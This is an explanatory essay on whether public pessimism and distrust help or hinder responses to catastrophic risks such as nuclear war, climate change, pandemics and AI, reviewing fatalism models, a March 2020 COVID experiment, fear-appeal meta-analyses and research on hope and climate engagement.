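# Do collective pessimism and social distrust help or hinder responses to catastrophic technology risk?

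## Pessimism, distrust and what counts as a response

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that something people have made kills or ruins a large part of humanity. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and climate change, which comes mostly from burning fossil fuels, is a slower one. Many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Pandemics, natural or engineered, call for many of the same responses. No single person can remove such a danger, so a society's safety depends partly on what millions of people believe about how likely the disaster is, whether anyone can prevent it, and whether other people will do their part.

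Many of those beliefs are negative at the moment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries and found that on average 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had low trust or none (*Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard*, 2026). Worry about AI is common too. Some writers fear that people who expect the worst and trust nobody will give up and stop cooperating. Others think governments control dangerous things because the public is frightened and suspicious. They disagree partly because "pessimism" and "distrust" each cover several beliefs, which lead to different behaviour.

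### Pessimism, fatalism and hope

Pessimism is the expectation that things will probably go badly, whether or not one thinks people could change that. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be much the same whatever people do. Let p be the chance of disaster if everyone carries on as now, and q the chance if people act. A pessimist thinks p is high, while a fatalist thinks p − q is close to zero. Someone who puts the risk at 80% as things stand and 20% with a good treaty is therefore a pessimist but not a fatalist. A fatalist can also be an optimist. Someone who puts the risk at 2% either way has as little reason to act as a fatalist who expects disaster.

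The philosopher Mara van der Lugt makes much the same point in *Pessimism*, against Noam Chomsky, who had offered readers a choice between optimism and giving up. Van der Lugt replies that pessimism in the philosophical tradition is mostly a refusal to take progress for granted, and that Albert Camus, one of its central figures, was also among the most politically committed philosophers. People who are too sure that all will turn out well may also end up doing nothing. In a later book, *Hopeful Pessimism*, van der Lugt concludes that people should avoid fatalism rather than pessimism. The distinction is sound, but the example of Camus shows only that a person can be both a pessimist and an activist. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how often the two go together.

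Hope does not require optimism. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) treats as standard, to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible, while an optimist also thinks it likely. A patient can hope for a cure without expecting one. So a pessimist can hope, and a fatalist about some disaster cannot hope that people will prevent it. Despair is the loss of hope that goes with fatalism about something one cares about. (A fatalist who doesn't care is merely indifferent.)

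Efficacy is the belief that action works, whether one's own action (personal efficacy) or a group's (collective efficacy). *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* is about people who believe that their own actions cannot affect climate change. This low personal efficacy is close to fatalism but milder. A person can know that one household's emissions are tiny and still think that a carbon tax would work.

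Four people might read the same forecasts about a new technology and each put the chance of a catastrophe in the next thirty years at 30% if things continue as they are. They would give the same answers to a survey that covered only the size of the danger, even if their other views differed.

Ruth thinks the chance of disaster will stay at 30% whatever anyone does. She has no reason to vote or march over it, but she might stock a cellar, because someone who thinks people can't make a disaster less likely can still try to survive one.

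Omar thinks sensible rules would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5%. He blames nobody in particular, and he expects officials and most other people to do their part. He will probably pay a tax for safety and follow official advice. He may also leave the whole matter to officials.

Ines shares Omar's 5% estimate, but she blames the companies that build the technology and believes they hide what they know. She feels outrage, which is anger at a harm or danger that one blames on someone. She is the most likely of the four to protest, and a company's voluntary promise will not satisfy her.

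Piet also believes in the 5%, provided everybody joins in, but he expects others to cheat. He is a conditional cooperator, someone who will contribute to a common good if he expects others to do the same, so he keeps his money when asked for a voluntary sacrifice. Yet he might well vote for a compulsory rule, because it binds the cheats as well. He might also back a treaty with verification, meaning checks that let one party see whether another is keeping the agreement without having to trust it.

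These are guesses about motives, and real people have mixed motives. But if the guesses are even roughly right, the 30% figure all four share predicts very little of what they do.

### Whom people distrust

Omar and Piet differ in social trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted. The usual survey question is whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs "to be very careful" with them. *Regulation and Distrust*, by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, takes this question from the World Values Survey. Institutional trust is confidence that a body, such as a government or a company, is competent and means well. Under the OECD guidelines described in Algan's *Trust and social capital*, people rate parliament, the police and the civil service separately, from 0 to 10. The separate scores matter because people tend to trust the police, the courts and the civil service much more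 than they trust national governments.

Competence and good intentions are also separate qualities, and the OECD bases its framework for measuring trust on this distinction. A citizen may think that the health ministry means well but is incompetent, or that a technology firm is highly capable but unscrupulous. Ines holds the second view of the companies, so learning how clever their engineers are would not reassure her.

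Low trust also need not mean hostility. Jennings, Stoker and colleagues surveyed people in Australia, Italy, Britain and the United States in May and June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and distinguished between trust, mistrust and distrust. Mistrust here means being wary and checking before believing, while distrust is a settled expectation of bad faith. They suggested that policymakers might gain more from a mistrusting public that looks for information than from a trusting one. Elsewhere Stoker and Jennings argue that the level of trust matters less than whether people trust the right things. That seems correct, and it counts against any blanket claim that more trust is better, because confidence in an incompetent regulator is itself a risk.

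Distrusting the government is also different from feeling that one has no influence over it, although the two often go together. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 55% of people who felt confident about taking part in politics trusted their national government, compared with 28% of those who did not feel confident. The other 45% of the confident group did not report trust, and Ines is probably among them.

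### Four kinds of response

In *A Value-Belief-Norm Theory of Support for Social Movements*, Stern, Dietz and colleagues (1999) surveyed 420 Americans about the environment and found four distinct kinds of support: committed activism, low-effort citizenship such as writing to officials, acceptance of policies that are expensive or inconvenient for them, and changes in private life. A person can do a lot of one kind and none of the others, partly because they require different resources, such as money to donate or free time to demonstrate.

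For catastrophic risk it is convenient to group the kinds slightly differently.

- **Personal precaution** is what people do in their own lives, from wearing a mask to using less energy.
- **Political participation** covers voting on the issue, writing letters, giving money and protesting.
- **Support for policy** means accepting taxes, bans and regulations, including those that fall on oneself.
- **Agreements between companies or states** are promises to hold back or to share a burden. Ordinary people do not sign these, but they can press those who do.

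The three older dangers call for these in very different proportions. Climate change requires modest sacrifices from nearly everyone over decades, mostly through prices and rules, and nobody can feel the effect of their own restraint on the weather. Individual action matters far more in a pandemic. A mask or a vaccination can protect the wearer and the neighbours within weeks, and a government that cannot get people to comply loses one of its main tools. People can do little to protect themselves from nuclear weapons beyond taking shelter. A few governments make the decisions, so the public has to influence them through politics.

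States face a version of Piet's problem too. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett treats climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics as failures to supply global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it has contributed. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), Barrett sorts these goods by how many countries must take part. One capable country could build an asteroid defence for everybody. Eradicating polio requires every country, so a single holdout can prevent it. Slowing climate change requires the large emitters, but not small ones such as Monaco. Barrett also has a chapter on mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and limits on nuclear weapons fit that description. Distrust should do the most damage where one defector can ruin the effort and the least where one country can act alone.

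A well-designed agreement can work with very little trust. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded because it imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 free to let others pay. Anomaly accepts this but adds that the chemicals destroying the ozone had cheap substitutes, while clean energy at the time was expensive. The Montreal Protocol's design therefore explains only part of its success.

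### The two arguments

The case that gloom and distrust hinder a society, HINDER for short, runs as follows:

1. Gloom about a danger lowers people's belief that action against it works.
2. People act against a danger only if they believe that action works.
3. Distrust lowers cooperation among people and compliance with public rules.
4. Reducing a catastrophic risk takes both action and cooperation.
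5. So gloom and distrust make catastrophic risks harder to reduce.

The opposite case, HELP, has different premises:

1. People act only on dangers they take seriously.
2. Distrust of those who develop a dangerous technology creates demand for outside rules.
3. Governments answer that demand.
4. So gloom and distrust can make catastrophic risks easier to reduce.

The first step of HELP is incomplete without the further claim that gloom makes people take a danger seriously. That claim is plausible for pessimism, but Ruth also takes the danger seriously and does nothing to prevent it.

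The second premise of HINDER and the first of HELP can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the theory of Stern and colleagues, people feel obliged to act only when they believe both that something they value is under threat and that they can help to relieve the threat. The two sides disagree instead over HINDER's first premise, that a darker view of the danger weakens belief in a remedy. If it usually does, warnings discourage the action they are meant to prompt, but if it doesn't, a society can be as worried as the facts require without becoming less willing to act.

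HINDER mostly concerns distrust of neighbours and public authorities, while HELP mostly concerns distrust of whoever is building the dangerous technology. Algan gives the usual reason to worry about the first kind, which is that people who trust institutions more are more likely to obey laws and to accept short-term sacrifices for long-term gains. Ines could distrust a company but trust its regulator, which would be consistent with both arguments.

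The effects of distrust are less clear when people distrust others in general. Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that those with less trust had more regulation. Distrust accounted for about a third of the differences in how many steps it takes to open a business. In their model, people who expect entrepreneurs to harm others vote to restrict them, even when they know that officials take bribes, because they prefer corrupt regulation to none. They describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, not as proof, and the pattern did not hold among the poorer countries. Rules for opening a business are also very different from controls on a catastrophic technology. Still, the finding raises the possibility that the same distrust leads people to demand rules and then disobey them, which would be awkward for both sides of the debate.

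HELP's third premise depends on politics. Stern and colleagues quote two other scholars' view that it is often enough for those in power to believe that many people want something. Salience, or how people rank an issue against others, is a problem for this view. If a majority favours strict rules but votes on the price of food, politicians have little reason to act quickly.

### Correlations and experiments

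Researchers report most of the evidence on these premises using a few standard measures. One is the correlation, written r, which measures how closely two things vary together. It ranges from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

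A standardized difference, written d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes* gives the example of Dutch 21-year-olds, among whom men are about 13 centimetres taller than women on average. That is a d of 2, and a randomly picked man will be taller than a randomly picked woman about 92% of the time. For a d of 0.43, the median in a large collection of psychological findings, the figure is 62%, where 50% would mean no difference. Some studies report effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.1 means that the average moved by a tenth of a standard deviation. CEBMa's *Effect Sizes* gives rules of thumb for small, medium and large effects, which are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for d and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for a correlation, r. A small effect can still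 matter if it applies to a whole electorate.

We can't tell from any of these numbers alone what causes what. In the OECD data, among people who feel they have a say in what the government does, 69% trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who feel they have none. Having a say may create trust, but trust may equally make people feel heard, or a third factor may produce both. Voting for the governing party is an obvious candidate, because people who did so more often feel they have a say and also trust the government more.

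The evidence on both sides of the dispute about gloom is correlational, so it is open to the same doubt. *Evidence for motivated control* found in two surveys that people more distressed about climate change acted more and had stronger beliefs in efficacy, the reverse of what HINDER's first premise predicts. Distress may drive people to look for something they can do, or activists may simply read more bad news. In HINDER's favour, research described in Stanford University's *What actually motivates people to take climate action* (2026) found that confidence in government's ability to solve environmental problems predicted climate engagement better than anything else measured. But people who take part may gain confidence from doing so.

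A randomized experiment removes most of this doubt. If people are randomly assigned to read a message or not, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. Any later difference between them then comes from the message or from chance, and a large sample keeps the effect of chance small. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective one stressed both collective efficacy and the emotional benefits of taking part, and it raised climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This is much better evidence for HINDER's second premise than any survey, although it doesn't show how much each of the two themes contributed.

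Surveys and experiments on the same subject can give different impressions. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement. Hope correlated with engagement at r = 0.18, explaining about 3% of the variation, and all the purely correlational studies measured both at a single moment. Experimental attempts to raise hope increased engagement by d = 0.08, meaning that a person given the hopeful message would outscore one without it about 52% of the time. The survey correlation may partly reflect engagement making people more hopeful. The experiments, however, could have missed a larger effect, because a short message may barely change how hopeful someone is, and 21 of the 24 measured engagement immediately afterwards, too soon to detect a change that builds over months.

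## Fatalism and fear: when a greater danger makes people do less

HINDER's first premise is that gloom about a danger weakens belief in a remedy. This could be true because frightened people may stop listening. It could also be true because a greater danger sometimes makes a precaution less useful, in which case a person who gives it up is reasoning correctly. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) worked out when a greater danger has this second effect and looked for it among Americans and Britons in the first weeks of the pandemic.

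### How a precaution loses its value

Consider someone choosing between staying at home during an epidemic and seeing friends as usual. Let p now be the chance of catching the virus even while staying at home, for instance on a trip to the shops, and q the chance that the friends would pass it on. If the two risks are independent, going out brings a total chance of infection of p + q − pq. (Subtracting pq avoids counting twice the cases in which both the shops and the friends would have infected the person.) Staying at home leaves only p, so the gain from staying at home is

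(p + q − pq) − p = q(1 − p).

The precaution makes a difference only when the friends would have passed on the virus and the shops would not.

Suppose that p is 0.1 and q is 0.3. Going out means a 37% chance of infection and staying in means a 10% chance, so staying in lowers the risk by 27 percentage points. Then the person learns that the virus is far more infectious and revises p to 0.6 and q to 0.5. Going out now means an 80% chance of infection and staying in means a 60% chance. The benefit of staying in has shrunk to 20 points, although the risk has more than doubled for both choices.

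More danger does not always have this effect. The rise in q makes staying at home more worthwhile, while the rise in p makes it less so, and either change can outweigh the other. The table shows a virus for which both chances go up by ten percentage points at each step.

| p (risk at home) | q (risk from friends) | Chance of infection if going out | Gain from staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
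| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

Here the gain grows until p and q add up to 1, then shrinks. More generally, suppose p rises by k points for every point that q rises. A small rise of x in q adds x(1 − p) to the gain, and the matching rise in p subtracts kxq, so the gain shrinks whenever p + kq is greater than 1. When k is 1, as in the table, this can happen only to someone who already believes that going out carries at least a 75% chance of infection. That threshold is lower if the unavoidable part of the risk grows faster than the avoidable part. In the first example, p rose by 50 points and q by only 20, so k is 2.5 and the threshold is 40%.

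Even where the gain from staying in shrinks, most people will behave as before. In the model, a person stays in if the gain is larger than the extra risk they would accept to see their friends. When the gain falls from 27 percentage points to 20, someone who would accept 25 points of extra risk starts going out, but someone who would accept only 10 still stays in, and someone who would accept 40 was already going out. Rational fatalism should therefore change a population's behavior only modestly, unless many people would accept an extra risk close to the gain.

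The argument also depends on how likely the harm is, not on how bad it would be. A virus that is deadlier but no more infectious leaves p and q unchanged and makes each point of risk matter more, so everyone has more reason to stay at home. Warning people that a disaster is nearly certain might therefore produce this kind of fatalism, but warning them that it would be terrible should not.

Akesson and colleagues intend the model for risks to society as well as to individuals. For a treaty, p would be the chance of disaster with the treaty in force and q the extra chance without it. In the model, infection either happens or does not. That fits nuclear war fairly well but climate change poorly, because climate damage can be more or less severe. Someone who is certain that the world will warm by two degrees still has good reason to prevent a third degree.

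### The experiment of March 2020

Akesson and colleagues ran their experiment online from 26 to 29 March 2020, just after Britain went into lockdown. The 3,610 participants, about half of them American and half British, estimated how many people would catch the virus from one contagious person. Their average answer was 28, while expert estimates ranged from 1 to 6. Some participants answered 100, the maximum allowed, which raised the average, but excluding them did not change the main results.

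The experimenters randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group read that an infected person typically infects two others, a second read that the number is five, and the third read neither message. Published studies supported both figures. Comparing the first two groups with each other, rather than with the third, was sensible because both had just read about infectiousness and differed only in the number they were given. Afterwards, the average guess at how many people an infected person infects was about 21 among those told "two" and 26 among those told "five", against 29 among those who had read neither message. Both messages were therefore reassuring, "two" more so than "five", but roughly half of the people who read them still guessed a number above six.

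Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions over the next week, and over an average week two months later if the outbreak continued. For the later date, 93.7% of those told "two" said they would probably avoid meeting anyone at high risk, compared with 2.6 points fewer among those told "five". For frequent handwashing, the share was 98.4% among those told "two" and 1.3 points lower among those told "five". Willingness to work from home was 1.9 points lower in the "five" group, but that difference could easily be chance, and many people could not work from home anyway. The experimenters estimated that each additional person someone believed a carrier would infect made them half a percentage point less willing to avoid high-risk people and about one point less likely to be optimistic about the future.

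The people told "five" were not the more careful group in any of the six comparisons. They should have been if people simply take more care when they see more danger, as the first premise of HELP suggests. This result comes from a randomized comparison and supports HINDER.

The fatalism effect was small, however, involving one to three people in a hundred. Participants overestimated the infectiousness of the virus several times over, yet almost all said they would wash their hands and keep away from vulnerable people. Because so many already intended to take these precautions, it was easier to detect people whom the larger number discouraged than people it made more careful. The outcomes were also only intentions, reported by members of a paid survey panel that was not representative of either country's population.

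The result fits the model but does not test it, because the analysis does not use participants' own estimates of p and q. Akesson and colleagues mention another explanation, that people who think nearly everyone will catch the virus see little public benefit in their own restraint. They also cite Jason Kerwin's earlier experiment on HIV in Malawi, which found fatalism in some groups but not on average. Small effects can still add up across a country, and Akesson and colleagues calculate that lowering Americans' estimates by eight people per case would save lives worth $3.7 billion through handwashing alone, assuming people do what they say they will.

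### Witte's account of fear

Participants in that experiment read a number and looked at a diagram, but public campaigns often try to frighten people with a picture of a diseased lung or a story about a fatal crash. Psychologists call such messages fear appeals and have been testing them since the 1950s. Some early researchers thought a moderate scare motivates people while a severe one makes them turn away.

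In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a more detailed account, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who encounter a frightening message first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are satisfied on both counts try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

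Witte's frightened person and the rational fatalist both fail to act, but they would answer a survey very differently. The fatalist would still say the danger is great, while the person who is controlling fear may come to deny the danger and might even look like an optimist. Persuading either of them to act would take much the same thing, namely good evidence that the action works.

Witte and Mike Allen tested the account in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which pooled the existing experiments. People changed their behaviour most when strong fear was combined with a strong efficacy message, and were most defensive when it was combined with a weak one.

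### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest collection of experiments on frightening messages, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with no message. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a person who saw it would score higher than someone who did not about 58% of the time. The messages had a larger effect on fear itself, raising it by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where experimenters measured it.

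Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 with an efficacy message and about half that, 0.21, without one. This supports only a mild version of Witte's account, because appeals without an efficacy message should have had a negative effect if they drove people into denial. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

That conclusion describes an average, and results vary enormously between experiments. In one by Wong and Cappella (2009), with more than 500 participants, a frightening message against smoking raised intentions by 0.81 when paired with strong efficacy information, but did not raise them when that information was weak. In another, a warning about drugs had an effect of 1.66 when the drug was fictional and a slightly negative effect when it was marijuana. People may be easier to frighten about something unfamiliar, although they also give up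 nothing by promising to avoid a fictional drug.

It is harder to say whether strong fear works less well than moderate fear. Only 21 samples came from experiments with at least three levels of fear. In these, strong fear did about as well as moderate fear (d = −0.05), but the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest backfire or a modest benefit is possible. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) cites two studies which found that the relation between fear and persuasion within the same person follows a curve. Averages across people could easily hide this, since the same message may overwhelm one person and only mildly worry another.

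Bigsby and Albarracín looked only at intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and found an average effect of 0.31 across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Dolores Albarracín worked on both reviews, and the second reused just over half of the first one's samples, so it is not independent confirmation. However, the second review separates the two kinds of efficacy. Messages that told people the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

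The best evidence on this comes from 19 comparisons, with 2,166 participants, in which everyone received a frightening message and the experimenters varied only the efficacy information. People who read that the recommended action works scored higher than the others by d = 0.79, well over twice the average effect of the fear appeals. Again, adding assurances about readers' own ability made little difference. Some comparison groups had read that the action did not work, which widens the gap, and only one experiment in the whole collection varied self-efficacy alone. With those reservations, the finding suggests that fear appeals depend most on people believing that the action works, a belief fatalists lack.

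This evidence comes mostly from health research, which supplied 80% of the messages in the newer review. The effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for a group of topics that included vaccines and other diseases. For the environment it was 0.06, based on 11 comparisons, which is too small to notice in a single person. The topics differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that messages about climate change can't offer a remedy as convincing as those for cancer. Someone frightened of cancer can go for a screening and personally benefit from it, while a person acting alone can do almost nothing to change the outcome of climate change.

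Two other results from Tannenbaum and colleagues support the same conclusion. Fear appeals worked better for one-time actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), and cutting emissions mostly requires repeated actions. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was, without making it personal, improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Warnings about remote catastrophes often take this form. Casting a vote or signing a petition is a one-time action, so fear might increase political participation more than it changes daily habits, but few of these experiments covered politics.

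Evidence on actual behaviour is thin. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw a milder version. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute over such messages back to the 1960s and cites recent critics who believe they work only in very rare cases. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín herself advises against relying on fear alone and recommends teaching people the skills they need. She also points out that the experiments compared more and less frightening messages rather than frightened and calm people.

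### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The health experiments do not show what fear does when the danger is shared. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was designed to arouse negative emotions about climate change. Others made the danger feel closer or had people write a letter to a member of a future generation.

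The experiment had four outcomes. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion paper, describes how the researchers measured three of them. Participants rated their agreement with four statements, such as that climate change is a global emergency, and their support for nine policies, including higher carbon taxes. They could then choose to do a dull task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations of digits. The researchers had a tree planted for each page a participant finished, up to eight. The fourth outcome was willingness to share information about climate change.

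Of the 11 interventions, the gloomy message raised willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. No other effect in the experiment was as large. The best intervention for belief raised it by 2.3%, and the letter to a future generation raised support for policies by 2.6%. Vlasceanu and colleagues report that none of the interventions, including the gloomy message, got people to do more of the tedious work that got trees planted, and that several led them to do less.

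People thus readily shared alarming messages, but the messages did not lead them to make more effort, at least within a single session. Campaigners who judge a frightening message by how widely people share it could badly overrate it. But the tree task is a narrow test, since it measures patience with a boring chore. People who had just written a letter may have had less patience left, and scores on the task correlate only weakly with other tests of environmental behaviour. Sharing also has some value, because posting an alarming article is an easy form of political participation.

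In the British part of the experiment, researchers also asked their 418 participants at the end of the session how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. In results published in 2026, people who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers suggest that dread may be fear so intense that it saps motivation, which would fit the old idea that too much fear can make people do less.

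The evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their feelings in general, not about climate change, and did so after answering the policy questions. All ten emotions together, along with gender, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in policy support and did not significantly predict work on the tree task. With ten emotions and three outcomes, there were thirty relationships to test, so one or two would look significant by chance alone. The result for dread is also weak evidence about fatalism, because helplessness, another emotion on the list, is closer to fatalism and showed no clear relation to policy support.

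### The belief that it is too late

Some people openly take the fatalistic view that it is too late to prevent climate breakdown, a position critics call doomism. The commentary *I have no future* calls doomism a misunderstanding of the science, because every reduction in warming still saves something. In terms of Akesson's model, doomists treat a danger that comes in degrees as all-or-nothing. The commentary also maintains that doomism undermines action, but that claim needs data to support it.

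An experiment in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* comes closest to directly testing whether fatalism makes people do less. Some participants read material suggesting that nobody can solve climate change, and others read something neutral. The first group became more convinced that the problem was unsolvable and more reluctant to do anything climate-friendly, though the two groups' belief in climate change did not measurably differ. The experiment thus came close to changing fatalism without changing pessimism, which surveys cannot do, and the added fatalism was enough to reduce willingness to act. Because the belief came first, the result also answers the objection that people call a problem hopeless merely to excuse their own inaction. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, and the experiment measured what people were willing to do shortly after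 reading.

*A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, which draws on interviews in Poland, suggests where such a belief comes from outside the laboratory. People became more hopeless the more they learned about failed attempts to stop climate change, and they pointed to rising emissions and the lack of decisive political action. Their fatalism was mainly a low opinion of what humanity would do, and only secondarily a view about the climate. Yet the same people kept finding reasons for hope. One young woman said that she was not optimistic but hoped a catastrophe was still avoidable.

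Settled doomism seems to be fairly rare. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, a survey of 1,431 Canadians in late summer 2025, only 11 to 12% believed that climate action no longer matters. The share reached 37% among users of the social network Bluesky, though the survey can't show whether social media makes people fatalistic or attracts people who already are. About 18% of Canadians remembered a headline in which David Suzuki, the country's best-known environmentalist, said it was too late.

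Canadians were much worse at judging one another, guessing on average that 42% of the population were doomers, more than three times the real share. An error like this could do harm even among people who are not fatalists. A conditional cooperator like Piet might hold back because he thinks four in ten of his neighbours have given up.

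## Hope: which kinds go with action

A fatalist about climate change cannot hope that people will prevent it, but may feel hopeful anyway, for instance because the forecasts could be wrong. People who say they are hopeful may therefore believe different things. Some see something useful they can do, alone or with others. Some trust governments, engineers or the public to deal with the problem, and some think there isn't much of a problem.

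Psychologists distinguish constructive hope, which rests on the possibility of acting against a danger, from denial hope, which rests on the belief that the danger is not serious. Trust that society will cope is harder to classify. A citizen who expects officials to do their part has constructive hope if she believes her own vote and taxes will help make the rules work. If she merely assumes that others will deal with the danger, her hope gives her no more reason to act than denial would.

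### What people are hopeful about

*Hopium or empowering hope?* found an average correlation of 0.18 between hope and climate engagement, but that figure combines different kinds of hope. The review also grouped the survey results by what people were hopeful about.

| What the hope was about | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions people could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
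| A text or video they had just seen | 9 | 0.26 |
| Goals and solutions for society | 13 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| The problem being minor or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

Hope about acting accounts for 16% of the variation in engagement, compared with 3% for all kinds of hope together. People with more denial hope tend to engage less, and this relation is equally strong. Hope about acting has a higher correlation with engagement (0.40) than hope about society (0.25), but the difference could be chance, so the surveys do not establish that one predicts engagement better than the other.

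Both strong correlations may also have a simple explanation. People who feel hopeful when they think about joining a campaign are probably already somewhat inclined to join, so the question partly measures the willingness that researchers want to predict. Someone who is hopeful because they believe climate change is harmless has no reason to act, hopeful or not. The −0.40 correlation may come entirely from that belief. If so, it supports HELP's first premise, that people act only on dangers they take seriously, and is not evidence against hope.

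Hope about society often depends on what other people are doing. In *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, participants often found hope in seeing others become aware of the problem and change their habits. Seeing such changes could matter to a conditional cooperator like Piet because they are evidence that others will contribute.

### What hopeful messages change

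Surveys taken at a single moment can't show whether making people more hopeful would increase their engagement. The experiments in the review can, and their hopeful messages raised engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations. But the messages also raised hope by only 0.31. If hope causes engagement as strongly as the survey correlation of 0.18 suggests, that increase in hope should raise engagement by about 0.31 × 0.18, or 0.06, which is close to what the experiments found. On this reading, hope does increase engagement, and the effect was small because the messages didn't raise hope enough.

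If messages increased engagement by raising hope, those that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They did, but this pattern disappeared without one unusual study. The review therefore leaves open the possibility that successful messages work by strengthening people's sense of efficacy, with hope as a by-product.

Messages about what the reader could personally contribute also seemed to raise engagement more than messages about what society could do, though the evidence is weak. The most common interventions told people that society could solve the problem, using news of recent policies, for example, or pictures of climate marches. Twelve of these raised engagement by an average of 0.05, which could easily be chance. Two messages about personal contribution had an effect of 0.18. Two longer programmes, such as a training course, had an effect of 0.49, but they only compared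 participants before and after, so something else may have caused the change.

A more recent trial found that even a personal message may not be enough to make people intend to act. Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, randomly assigned 1,039 Americans aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three short videos with the same teenage actor. In one she described persuading the mayor to add bike lanes, in another she complained that nobody cared and that she did not know what to do, and in the third she talked about a favourite book. The upbeat video made viewers more hopeful and more convinced that they could help. It did not make them more likely to say they would do anything over the next six months, and the defeatist video did not make them less likely to.

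Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and the general public, who mostly do little about climate change. Only one of the 46 studies in the review sampled climate activists. The experiments therefore show how hard it is to use a short message to get uninvolved people started, and provide very little evidence about people who already campaign.

### The case that hope sedates

Critics of hopeful messages talk of "hopium", a hope that dulls people like opium. *Is hope good for motivating collective action* (van Zomeren, Pauls and Cohen-Chen, 2019) describes how this might happen. People under stress can try to change its cause or try to feel better. If hope mainly helps them feel better, they have less despair to escape and so less need to act.

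Van Zomeren and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,020 Americans. In the first, with 288 participants, some people read that the world could still meet its target of limiting warming to 2°C, while others read that this was nearly impossible. Hope averaged 4.43 on a six-point scale in the first group and 4.16 in the second. The groups did not differ measurably in anger, belief in what Americans could achieve together, or willingness to join a protest. The other two experiments also raised hope without raising the motivation to act collectively, and the researchers conclude that hope about climate change seems mainly to regulate people's feelings.

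The results do not show that these messages act as a sedative, because they barely changed people's willingness to act. The first experiment was also much too small to detect a realistic benefit. Hope differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation between the groups, and its correlation with willingness to act was 0.19. Even if hope does cause action, the expected gain was therefore about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and detecting that reliably would take more than ten thousand participants.

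*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) provides better evidence of sedation. In its main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message made the danger look smaller without strengthening their belief that action works, which brings it close to denial hope. However, the pessimistic message may have raised motivation, so the comparison doesn't prove that the optimistic one lowered it.

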